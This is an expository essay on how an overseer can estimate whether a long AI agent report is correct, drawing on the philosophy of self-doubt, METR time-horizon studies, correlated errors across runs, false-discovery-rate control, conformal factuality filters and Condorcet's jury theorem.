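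Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, find a mathematical mistake in the usual reconstruction of the regress, which multiplies together a series of probabilities below 1. Their example is a mathematician who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Multiplying leaves out the possibility that this answer is right even if the mathematician is wrong about their own reliability, perhaps because two slips cancelled out. An overseer would make the same mistake by taking 67% as the probability that the agent's conclusion is true, without allowing for the chance that it is true even though the argument is unsound.

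Suppose that at each level a claim has a 0.9 probability of being true if the judgement above it is correct, and 0.5 if it isn't. With one level of doubt, the mathematician's confidence in the sum is 0.9. With two it is 0.86, and with three 0.844. It never falls below five sixths with any number of levels, whereas multiplying ten 0.9s together gives 0.35. With some other probabilities, confidence rises as levels are added. In each case, each higher level changes the confidence less than the one before.

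Millican also denies that reason requires anyone to continue the regress. Estimating one's own error rate is worthwhile because past successes and failures provide evidence for the estimate. A record of how accurate those estimates were might justify one more adjustment, but after that there is usually no information left to use. An overseer can therefore adjust for an agent's record, and perhaps for their own record of judging agents, and then reasonably stop.

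### Long deductions from a secure premise

These replies stop the regress, but they don't affect Hume's first point, that people make mistakes in applying good rules. In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter uses that point to argue that even flawless deduction from a single justified belief can lead to an unjustified one. Suppose someone starts from one premise they have excellent reason to believe and makes a very long series of simple deductions, each from the result of the last. They make no mistakes and have no other evidence about the conclusion. Because they know that people sometimes make mistakes even in simple deductions, they should still think it likely that they have made one somewhere. Schechter infers that they should not believe the conclusion.

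Adams's theorem doesn't account for this doubt. If an argument is valid and its only premise is certain, the conclusion is certain too. The doubt arises because the reasoner may have misapplied a rule or linked two deductions incorrectly. The lottery and preface paradoxes depend on combining many premises, so someone can avoid them by giving up conjunction closure while still trusting deductions from one premise. Schechter's case gives reason to doubt those deductions too. Lasonen-Aarnio had raised a similar problem for knowledge, but Schechter's argument concerns how confident a person can responsibly be, given what they know about their own fallibility.

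Schechter considers the objection that self-doubt affects only a person's opinion of their reasoning, so that someone whose deduction is flawless is justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that they are justified. Schechter replies with an example from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn, then learns that the plane is so high that lack of oxygen may have impaired their thinking without their noticing. The calculation is correct, but the pilot would be irresponsible to act on it without checking it. The example is especially relevant to an overseer, who must also decide whether to act on a conclusion without further checking.

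Another objection is that people can't coherently distrust their own basic rules of reasoning. The philosopher David Lewis compared such distrust to a consumer magazine that recommends products but rates itself as less reliable than a rival. Schechter doubts that the comparison shows that such distrust is irrational. Even if it does, someone can trust a rule completely and still worry that they misapplied it through inattention or fever.

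Schechter was writing about human thinkers, but an overseer can apply the argument to an agent by counting each deductive step as a possible source of error. Suppose the overseer has personally confirmed the text of the supply agreement, and the agent deduces a conclusion from it in 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake. The whole deduction then has about a 90% chance of being correct. At that error rate, the chance stays above the 0.95 threshold for the termination letter only if the deduction has at most 51 steps.

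Schechter argues that people should check their reasoning only as far as is reasonable given their limited resources. This responds to the problem that if every piece of reasoning needs a check, the check seems to need one too, and nobody could finish checking. Schechter adds that too much checking may introduce more errors than it removes.

A long deduction can still be worth finishing. Schechter's argument is about believing the conclusion, and an overseer can use a conclusion provisionally without accepting it. A 100-step deduction might lead to a clause nobody had noticed that lets either party leave without penalty after a change of ownership. If a lawyer then reads the clause and confirms that it applies, the overseer no longer has to rely on the 100 steps.

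## How errors are distributed in long model outputs

The product rule's figure of 67% for the agent's 40 steps assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If errors cluster, the figure changes, and an overseer should draw a different conclusion from finding an error.

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

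### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation of METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

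An agent with half-life h succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). Its 80% horizon is therefore about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is closer to a quarter than a third, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

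A constant failure rate per minute is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps has a half-life of 69 steps and gets 22 steps in a row right about 80% of the time. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People seemed to do better, completing about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, well above what a constant rate would predict for the longer ones.

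In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, under which the success rate at task length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k, where h is the length at which the success rate is 50%. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

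| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate | Success with a declining rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One seventieth | 99% | 95% |
| One third | 79% | 70% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

A declining rate improves the odds of success on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to get on short ones. Ord also warned that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

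### Why the curve can mislead

METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent then completes 94.5% of one-minute tasks, so its failure rate in the first minute appears to be 5.5%. It completes 39.1% of 30-minute tasks and 38.5% of 31-minute tasks, so its failure rate in the 31st minute appears to be 1.5%. The rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because nearly all the agent's successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

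Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR models an agent's success rate on tasks of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β determines how steeply success falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce exactly this curve. In a standard model of how tasks differ, any value of the Weibull shape parameter k that is at least β can produce it too. A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2), and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which is right. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but different failure rates, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, similar to the values that had persuaded Ord.

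An overseer who has tested an agent only on short chains needs to know which of these is right. Suppose the agent gets every step right in 90% of 10-step chains. If k describes what happens within a chain, the agent will get every step right in about 66% of 40-step chains when k is 1, 79% when k is 0.6, and 19% when k is 2.

### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent several times on the same task helps because the task's difficulty stays the same. If the failure rate within a task is constant, two 30-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 60-minute run on a task that is equally hard per minute. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent has a 27% chance of succeeding in both of two runs on a 30-minute task, and the same chance of succeeding in a single run on a 60-minute task.

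If the failure rate rises during a task, the second half hour of a long run is riskier than the first, so two 30-minute runs both succeed as often as one run of less than 60 minutes. If the rate falls, the equivalent single run is longer than 60 minutes. In Zhao's model, two runs of length t both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t. Comparing the success rates of paired and single runs therefore gives an estimate of 1/k, which is below 1 if the failure rate rises and above 1 if it falls.

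Zhao applied this method to METR's two public data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. No model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that failure rates decline within tasks, though they don't rule it out. For the five strongest models in the first release, the intervals were entirely below 1 even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which suggests that their failure rates rise within tasks. The second release was less clear, with intervals entirely below 1 for three of the five strong models that had enough data for the same comparison. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human attempts, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 1.

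These results rest on three assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data: runs on the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, long tasks have the same mix of difficulties per minute as short ones, and METR's curve has the right shape. If runs share some temporary fault, they will agree too often and the failure rate will appear to rise. Interpreting k as a change in the failure rate during a task also requires the first half hour of a long task to resemble a complete half-hour task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents.

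### Whether a second run is a second opinion

An AI system's repeated runs on the same task agree more often than independent runs would. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated how often all of a system's runs on a METR task would have the same result if its chance of success depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent. Under those assumptions, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been unanimous, but 83% were. For many tasks, a system either can do the task or can't, and luck in a particular run matters little.

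Agreement rates depend on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three independent runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight all agree only about 43% of the time. A high agreement rate over many runs indicates a more consistent system than the same rate over two or three.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent succeeded in about 20% of runs. It failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10. If it had had the same 20% chance of success on every task, it would have failed all eight runs on about 23 tasks and succeeded in all eight on practically none. Results vary more between runs on some other tasks. In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests scientific discovery, two agents repeated their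 first result in 78% of later runs. They solved a problem in 85% of later runs if they had solved it the first time, and in 30% if they had not.

These figures measure whether runs succeed, but an overseer who reruns an agent sees only whether its answers agree. If two failed runs give different answers, the overseer can tell that at least one is wrong. If both runs make the same error, comparing them won't reveal it. Suppose each run makes an error in 1% of claims, and whenever both runs are wrong about a claim, they give the same wrong answer. The table compares independent errors with a case in which the second run repeats 80% of the first run's errors.

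| | Independent errors | 80% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the second run contradicts | 99 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Chance that a claim is true if the runs agree | 99.99% | 99.2% |
| Chance that the first run's claim is true if they disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss from relying on an agreed claim for the termination letter | About £100 | About £7,600 |

A second run would make the lawyer's £1,000 check unnecessary if errors were independent, but the check is still well worth paying for if errors repeat across runs. Disagreement between runs is equally informative in both cases, so an overseer can use a second run to find claims that need checking, without treating agreement as confirmation.

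Some errors are more likely to recur than others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided their errors into a consistent part, such as always choosing the same wrong option, and a random part. The random share was larger on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Even on the same question, errors were more random in runs with more reasoning than usual than in shorter runs, although accuracy was similar. In one model family, the larger models' errors on easy questions were more consistent than the smaller models' errors. A second run may therefore be more useful for checking a long argument than for checking a simple reading of a clause. The study tested models from 2025, so the sizes of these differences may have changed.

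### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Experiments that score every step make it easier to see whether errors make later errors more likely. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant success rate per step fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered after an error. Part of this fall is expected, because one wrong balance makes later balances wrong too.

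Some models failed much more abruptly than a constant error rate per step would predict. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts at 8 steps. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded in about 76% at 16 steps, but it succeeded in only 13%. Mittal tested older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may last much longer before they fail.

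Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built SALT, a benchmark that separates inherited errors from new ones more carefully. They tested 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six main tasks. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output, working out which logical statements are true and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. A computer generates each problem with its only correct answer, so every number, letter or word in a model's output is either right or wrong, and no human or other model has to judge it.

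Models were more accurate near the start of an output than later. Outputs with no errors so far usually stayed correct, but when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, a later unit had only about a 50% chance of being right. This alone doesn't show that errors cause more errors, since a hard problem can produce mistakes from beginning to end. The scoring also matches units by position, so a model that skips one word may get no credit for the words after it.

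To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the models' DNA answers and had the models write the next letter again. The correct letter depends only on the original sequence, so an earlier mistake doesn't change what the next letter should be. Yet replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered the chance of getting the next letter right by about 23 percentage points on average, and correcting earlier mistakes raised it by about 12 points. The overall share of correct letters affected accuracy more than the last ten letters did. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when the share of earlier errors was the same, but nearly all of this decline occurred within the first 67 letters.

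Models trained to reason step by step were also vulnerable to earlier mistakes. Vulnerability varied by task: models were more robust when predicting a program's output and more fragile in one of the matrix tasks. All the tasks are artificial, and they were hard for the models. On average, the models got only about 38% of the DNA letters right, although a short program could do that task perfectly. The results are good evidence that errors can spread, but a poor guide to how fast they would spread in a report whose claims are 99% accurate.

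Studies of ordinary factual writing give mixed results on whether errors become more common later in an output. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš asked 16 small models five related questions in a single prompt. The models answered the first question correctly 51% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. After three wrong answers in a row, their accuracy on the next question was 24%, compared with 45% otherwise. Half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, so some of these runs of errors probably occurred because the topic was obscure. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), by contrast, found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of longer outputs.

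Removing old mistakes from a model's view can help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones, and telling them to verify their work only partly solved the problem. They kept going for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. But Mittal found that performance fell faster when the visible history was shortened. The tasks may explain the difference, since the first experiment required only recent information. An overseer who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning should therefore restart it from the last correct step, keeping the correct work in view and removing the faulty work.

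### Whether confidence scores find the errors

If a system gave its false claims lower confidence scores, an overseer could find most of the errors by checking the least confident claims first. Researchers often measure this ranking ability by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A system can be well calibrated without this ability. If it gives every claim in a 99% accurate report a confidence of 99%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help the overseer decide which claims to check.

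On SALT, many models' confidence scores for individual units within one output had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. In a report with 198 true claims and two false ones, an overseer who starts with the claims with the lowest confidence scores will check, on average, 99 true claims before reaching a given false one if the AUROC is 0.5, 59 if it is 0.7, and about 10 if it is 0.95. Scores for whole lines, compared across many outputs, were more informative than scores for single units. The probabilities that models assigned to their own words worked better than the confidence ratings they gave when prompted.

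Amit and colleagues compared models of the same design and size with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by 78% and calibration by 61% in relative terms, but made ranking 23% worse. Calibration improved because accuracy did, not because the models became better at detecting their mistakes. An overseer who switches to a reasoning model may therefore receive fewer false claims but find the remaining ones harder to locate. These figures come from artificial tasks, so an overseer should test how well the scores rank claims from real reports before using them to decide what to check.

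### The agent's report when errors cluster

When an agent's average error rate is 1%, the chance that the argument for its main conclusion is sound still depends on how the errors are distributed. The table gives three invented error patterns with this average. In the second, 95% of reports have an error rate of 0.5% and the other 5% have a rate of 10.5%, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the files. In the third, the agent rarely makes a first mistake, but once it does, half of the later steps in the chain are false.

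| Pattern of errors | Chance that all 40 steps are right | Average number of false steps in a chain that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 67% | 1.2 |
| A few bad reports | 78% | 1.8 |
| One mistake leads to others | 96% | 11 |

Clustering makes the argument more likely to be sound, because the same number of errors falls in fewer chains. In the third pattern, the argument passes the 0.95 threshold for the termination letter. But an overseer who knows only the average can't assume any of these patterns, and can be sure only of the 60% that comes from adding up the doubts. To do better, the overseer needs to check complete chains from past reports and count how many contain no errors.

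When errors cluster, finding one false claim is also evidence against the others. Suppose the overseer checks one randomly chosen claim outside the chain and finds that it is false. If errors are independent, the argument is still 67% likely to be sound. If errors come mostly from a few bad reports, there is now a 52.5% chance that this is one of them. The chance that the argument is sound falls from 78% to 39%, and each unchecked claim is only about 94% likely to be true. The claim about the notice period is then no longer probable enough for the termination letter, even though the error had nothing to do with the notice period.

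Finding no errors raises the overseer's confidence for the same reason, but by less. If the overseer checks 20 random claims outside the chain and all are true, the chance that this is a bad report falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and the chance that the argument is sound rises from 78% to 81%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the ordinary 0.5% error rate on each of the 40 steps, and the overseer can reduce that doubt only by checking those steps.

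## Statistical guarantees for a list of claims

An overseer who accepts many claims at once can limit the chance of accepting even one false claim, called the familywise error rate, or the expected share of accepted claims that are false, called the false discovery rate. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995. If the overseer accepts R claims and V of them are false, the false share is V/R, or zero if the overseer accepts nothing. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over repeated uses of the same procedure.

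Suppose the agent's 200 claims are of three kinds, with independent errors. There are 100 names and dates (each 99.9% likely to be right), 60 summaries of single passages (99% each), and 40 readings of ambiguous clauses (90% each). The table shows how many claims the overseer can accept under different standards if it accepts the most probable claims first.

| Standard | Claims accepted | Expected number of false claims | Chance that all are true |
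|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 10% chance of any error | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Each claim at least 95% likely | 160 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Expected false share of at most 1% | 170 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Expected false share of at most 5% | 200 | 4.7 | 0.7% |

Under the 10% limit on the chance of any error, the overseer can't add even one summary to the names and dates, because that would raise the chance from 9.5% to 10.4%. The overseer can accept the whole report under the 5% limit on the share of false claims, because the 4.7 expected errors are 2.35% of the 200 claims.

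Limiting the chance of any error amounts to accepting the conjunction of the claims at a fixed threshold, so it suits purposes that a single error would defeat, such as vouching for the whole report or using all the accepted claims as premises in one argument. Limiting the share of accepted claims that are false is better when each error does a small amount of separate damage. For example, an investigator who plans to follow up every lead in a report loses an hour to each false lead, but would lose much more by discarding half the leads.

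The limit on the share of false claims doesn't ensure that every accepted claim is equally reliable. Of the readings of ambiguous clauses, 10% are false, but the more reliable names and dates bring down the overall share. After accepting the 160 better claims, the overseer could add 16 claims that each have only a 50% chance of being true and still meet the 5% limit. If the ninety-day notice period is one of the ambiguous readings, it is accepted under the limit but falls short of the 0.95 threshold for the termination letter.

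### Testing claims whose probabilities are unknown

The example assumes the overseer knows the probability that each claim is true. When they don't, they can sometimes test each claim and convert the results into e-values. An e-value is like the money left after starting with $1 and betting that a claim is true, at odds that would give no advantage if it were false. If the claim is false, the money left averages at most $1, so a large sum is evidence that the claim is true.

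The eBH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas published in 2022, uses e-values to limit the expected share of accepted claims that are false. With K candidate claims and a limit of α, the overseer accepts the k claims with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which those e-values are all at least K/(αk). With 200 candidates and a 10% limit, accepting a single claim requires an e-value of at least 2,000, while accepting 50 requires at least 40 for each.

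To see why this works, suppose the overseer accepts k claims. Each false one adds 1/k to the false share. Since its e-value E is at least K/(αk), 1/k is at most αE/K. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the false claims' e-values. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α, whether or not the errors are independent.

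Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, applied eBH to AI agents that look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The true patterns are unknown, so they estimated the share of false discoveries by trying to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgement, at least about 40% of their discoveries were false under every search method. Spending half of the queries on tests and applying eBH reduced the false share to around the 10% limit, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Some of that loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of candidates in advance. A new method, DISCO, adjusts to the number of candidates tested and found more true patterns than comparable methods with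 the same limit.

Controlling false claims can mean missing more true ones when the evidence may be faulty. *CADS* (2026) concerns biological screens in which a language model proposes candidates and some of the data may be contaminated. Its method found about 40% of the true effects and made almost no false discoveries. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 82%, but 37% of its discoveries were false. The new method's guarantee depends on how contamination occurs. When a single random draw decided whether contamination affected a whole campaign, the false share rose about a hundredfold, to 4.7%, although the average rate of contamination was the same. This was still within the limit, but the guarantee no longer applied.

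### Filtering claims with a calibrated cut-off

An overseer can't rerun a supply agreement to see whether the notice period comes out the same, as Madras and colleagues could with a model's recipes. But they may have past reports whose claims people have checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to use such labelled examples to filter new outputs. Their method, conformal filtering, has five steps:

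1. Split each labelled output into separate claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method generated five alternative answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
3. For each labelled output, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. If its highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.7, the cut-off must be just above 0.7.
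4. Arrange these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. To limit the chance of any error to α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Split and score each new output in the same way, drop every claim below the chosen cut-off, and merge the rest into a shorter answer.

With 50 labelled reports and a 10% limit, the overseer chooses the 46th lowest cut-off. If the new report is the same kind of case as the labelled ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among theirs. There is therefore a 46/51 chance, or just over 90%, that the chosen cut-off is high enough to leave only true claims in the report.

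The guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. It doesn't require the model to be accurate or the scores to be calibrated. It holds even if the scores are random, but the filter would then have to remove nearly all the claims. If each of the agent's 200 claims has an independent 1% chance of being false, a filter with random scores and a 90% target would keep only about 10 of them. The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how well the scores rank true claims above false ones.

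Stricter targets also need more labelled reports. With 50, the highest target the overseer can meet without dropping every claim is 50/51, or about 98%. A 99% target requires at least 99.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about 10% of the claims. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the results were close to the targets on average, but they varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. An overseer with a few dozen labelled reports has only one such split, so its result could fall below the target.

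### Filters that limit the false share

The original filter limits the chance of any error in an output, which is a demanding standard for a long report. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser version, in which at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims must be true with a chosen probability. For example, an overseer could require that at least 95% of the claims be true in at least 90% of reports. The other 10% of reports could then be entirely false, so the expected share of false claims in a report could be as high as 14.5%. In their tests, the looser version kept few additional claims.

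Several methods from 2026 limit the expected false share directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for AI judges that decide whether to accept another model's answers, and lets them look up evidence before giving up on an answer. The false share stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, including those with the smallest judge. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies a similar limit to models that describe images, and guarantees that at least 83% of the remaining claims are true on average. This average could be lower if the labelled sample is unrepresentative, so the method separately limits the chance of that.

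Limiting the false share is harder in one respect, because raising the cut-off can increase that share even though it never adds a false claim to an answer. If one of ten claims is false and a higher cut-off removes a true one, the false share rises from 10% to about 11%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses this problem in a test on medical answers.

### Keeping a step with the steps it depends on

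Filtering claims one at a time can ruin an argument. Suppose the filter removes the agent's claim that an amendment took effect in January, but keeps the next step, "the notice period is therefore ninety days". Even if every remaining claim is true, the reader can no longer see why the period is ninety days.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. A language model first draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. At each possible cut-off, the filter removes the claims that score below it, along with every claim that depends on them. Calibration works as before, except that a cut-off is safe only if the remaining argument is coherently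 factual.

On MATH, the method made 90% of outputs coherently factual while keeping about 80% of the claims. With an 85% target, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The older filter missed its targets when people judged its outputs by the stricter standard. On FELM, a more varied set of reasoning problems, the new method was slightly off target, perhaps because some of the graphs were wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had labels only for individual claims on FELM, whereas people had also judged whole filtered arguments on MATH.

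A coherent argument may still lack its conclusion. With a 90% target, only 64% of the coherent filter's error-free outputs on MATH contained a correct final answer, the same proportion as with the older filter. But its outputs were more useful to a model completing the solution. When GPT-4 completed solutions filtered with a 95% target, its error rate was 10% with the coherent filter and 26% with the older one, compared with 28% without a partial solution. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover the completed solutions, because the model has added new claims.

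This limitation is serious for the agent's 40-step argument, which has a 67% chance of being sound if errors are independent. If each step depends on the one before, the filter has to remove everything after the first step it drops, including the conclusion. A filter with a 90% guarantee can let the complete argument through in at most 77% of reports, which is the 67% in which the argument is sound plus up to 10% in which the filter misses an error. Up to 13% of the complete arguments that reach the overseer (10/77) could then be unsound. The graphs may also be less reliable for an argument this long, since Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to draw them for outputs with many claims.

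### Newer filters and their limits

Much of the later work tries to save more true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) trains a scoring method that combines how often a claim recurs with other signs, such as its place in the graph. In one problem, all 12 steps were correct but used a technique that the model rarely chose in its alternative answers, so several key steps never recurred. The filter dropped all 12 steps when it used the older scores, but kept nine with the trained scores. Across the MATH problems, with a target of 97%, the trained scores raised the number of claims kept per problem from 0.73 to 1.76, still less than a quarter of the 7.3 claims in an average solution. With targets of 98% and 99%, the filter removed every claim.

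Other researchers try to prevent errors before the output is finished. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each step of a scientific argument as the model writes it and have the model replace steps that fail. They report that 91.7% of outputs were valid, against a target of 90%. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also controls errors during generation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that filtered answers are often incomplete, and that asking a model to make them readable again can bring back false claims. It proposes sampling complete answers from a region where the model is likely to be right.

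These methods still need representative labels. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used claims written by GPT-4 to calibrate filters for another model's answers. The share of error-free outputs often fell below the target, especially on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filters then left far more outputs empty. An overseer who calibrates a filter on last year's agent therefore has no guarantee for this year's agent, even if the new one is more accurate.

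Chen and colleagues also object that the standard guarantee counts an empty output as correct. If a filter with a 90% guarantee empties half of all reports, up to 20% of the other half can contain a false claim. They recommend measuring accuracy separately among non-empty outputs and checking whether the claims left after filtering are enough to answer the question. In their tests, small models that check whether a source text supports a claim produced scores at least as useful as those of much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

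### What an average-case guarantee justifies

A 90% guarantee describes what happens on average over many calibration sets and new outputs. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which tests whether models have memorised particular texts, likewise points out that the any-error and false-share rates are properties of a test and don't describe the particular set of candidates being tested.

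The average is the right figure for an overseer who will filter 1,000 similar reports, since at most about 100 of them should contain a false claim after filtering. For a single report, the average can mislead in the same way as an agent's overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of reports are routine and 98% of these are free of errors after filtering, while the other 20% involve ambiguous clauses and only 58% of these are free of errors. The filter meets its 90% target overall, but an overseer who can see that a report involves ambiguous clauses should use 58% rather than 90% in the threshold rule.

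Calibrating separately for each kind of case reduces this problem. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does this for groups that a single average might hide, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the cut-off vary with the features of each case. But smaller groups have fewer labels. If 10 of the overseer's 50 labelled reports involve ambiguous clauses, the highest possible target for that group is 10/11, or about 91%, which is too low for the termination letter however good the scores are.

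*Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) explains more generally why a correct procedure may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. It distinguishes an output and the procedure that produced it from the "warrant", the reasons the output supports a particular claim or action. A filter's guarantee covers the truth of the remaining claims, but the overseer wants to know whether the company can leave the agreement. The filter could keep the true claim that the original agreement requires ninety days' notice and drop a less certain claim, also true, that an amendment changed this to sixty. The filtered report would then contain no errors and still lead the company to give the wrong notice.

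Smith's account of normic support and the knowledge-based accounts weren't developed for such filters, but can be applied to them. When a filter lets errors through in 10% of reports, an error that gets through needs no special explanation. Passing the filter is therefore merely statistical evidence and gives a claim no normic support. A claim that the agent quoted directly from the agreement may have normic support, but any such support was there before the filtering.

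On a knowledge-based account, whether an overseer should accept a claim depends on how the filter scores claims. If the agent assumed the ninety-day period without reading the clause, all five of its alternative answers will probably contain the same assumption, so a filter that counts repetitions will keep the claim, even if the actual period is sixty days. A filter that compares the claim with the text of the agreement would probably drop it. Both filters could have the same 90% guarantee, but only the second makes it likely that an overseer who accepts the claim is in a position to know it. An overseer can tell the two filters apart by using the same altered copy of the agreement used to test the agent.

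## Combining the verdicts of several checkers

An overseer who can't check every claim may ask several people or models to review each one and follow the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for doing so in 1785. If three checkers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five such checkers the figure is 99.1%, and with nine it is 99.9%.

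Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), concerns an odd number of independent and equally reliable voters who choose between two answers. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. The majority is less accurate than a single voter if each is right less than half the time. For example, when three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

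The 97.2% is an average over unanimous and split votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for the margin. If each checker is right with probability p, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). A unanimous vote of three checkers is right 99.9% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single checker.

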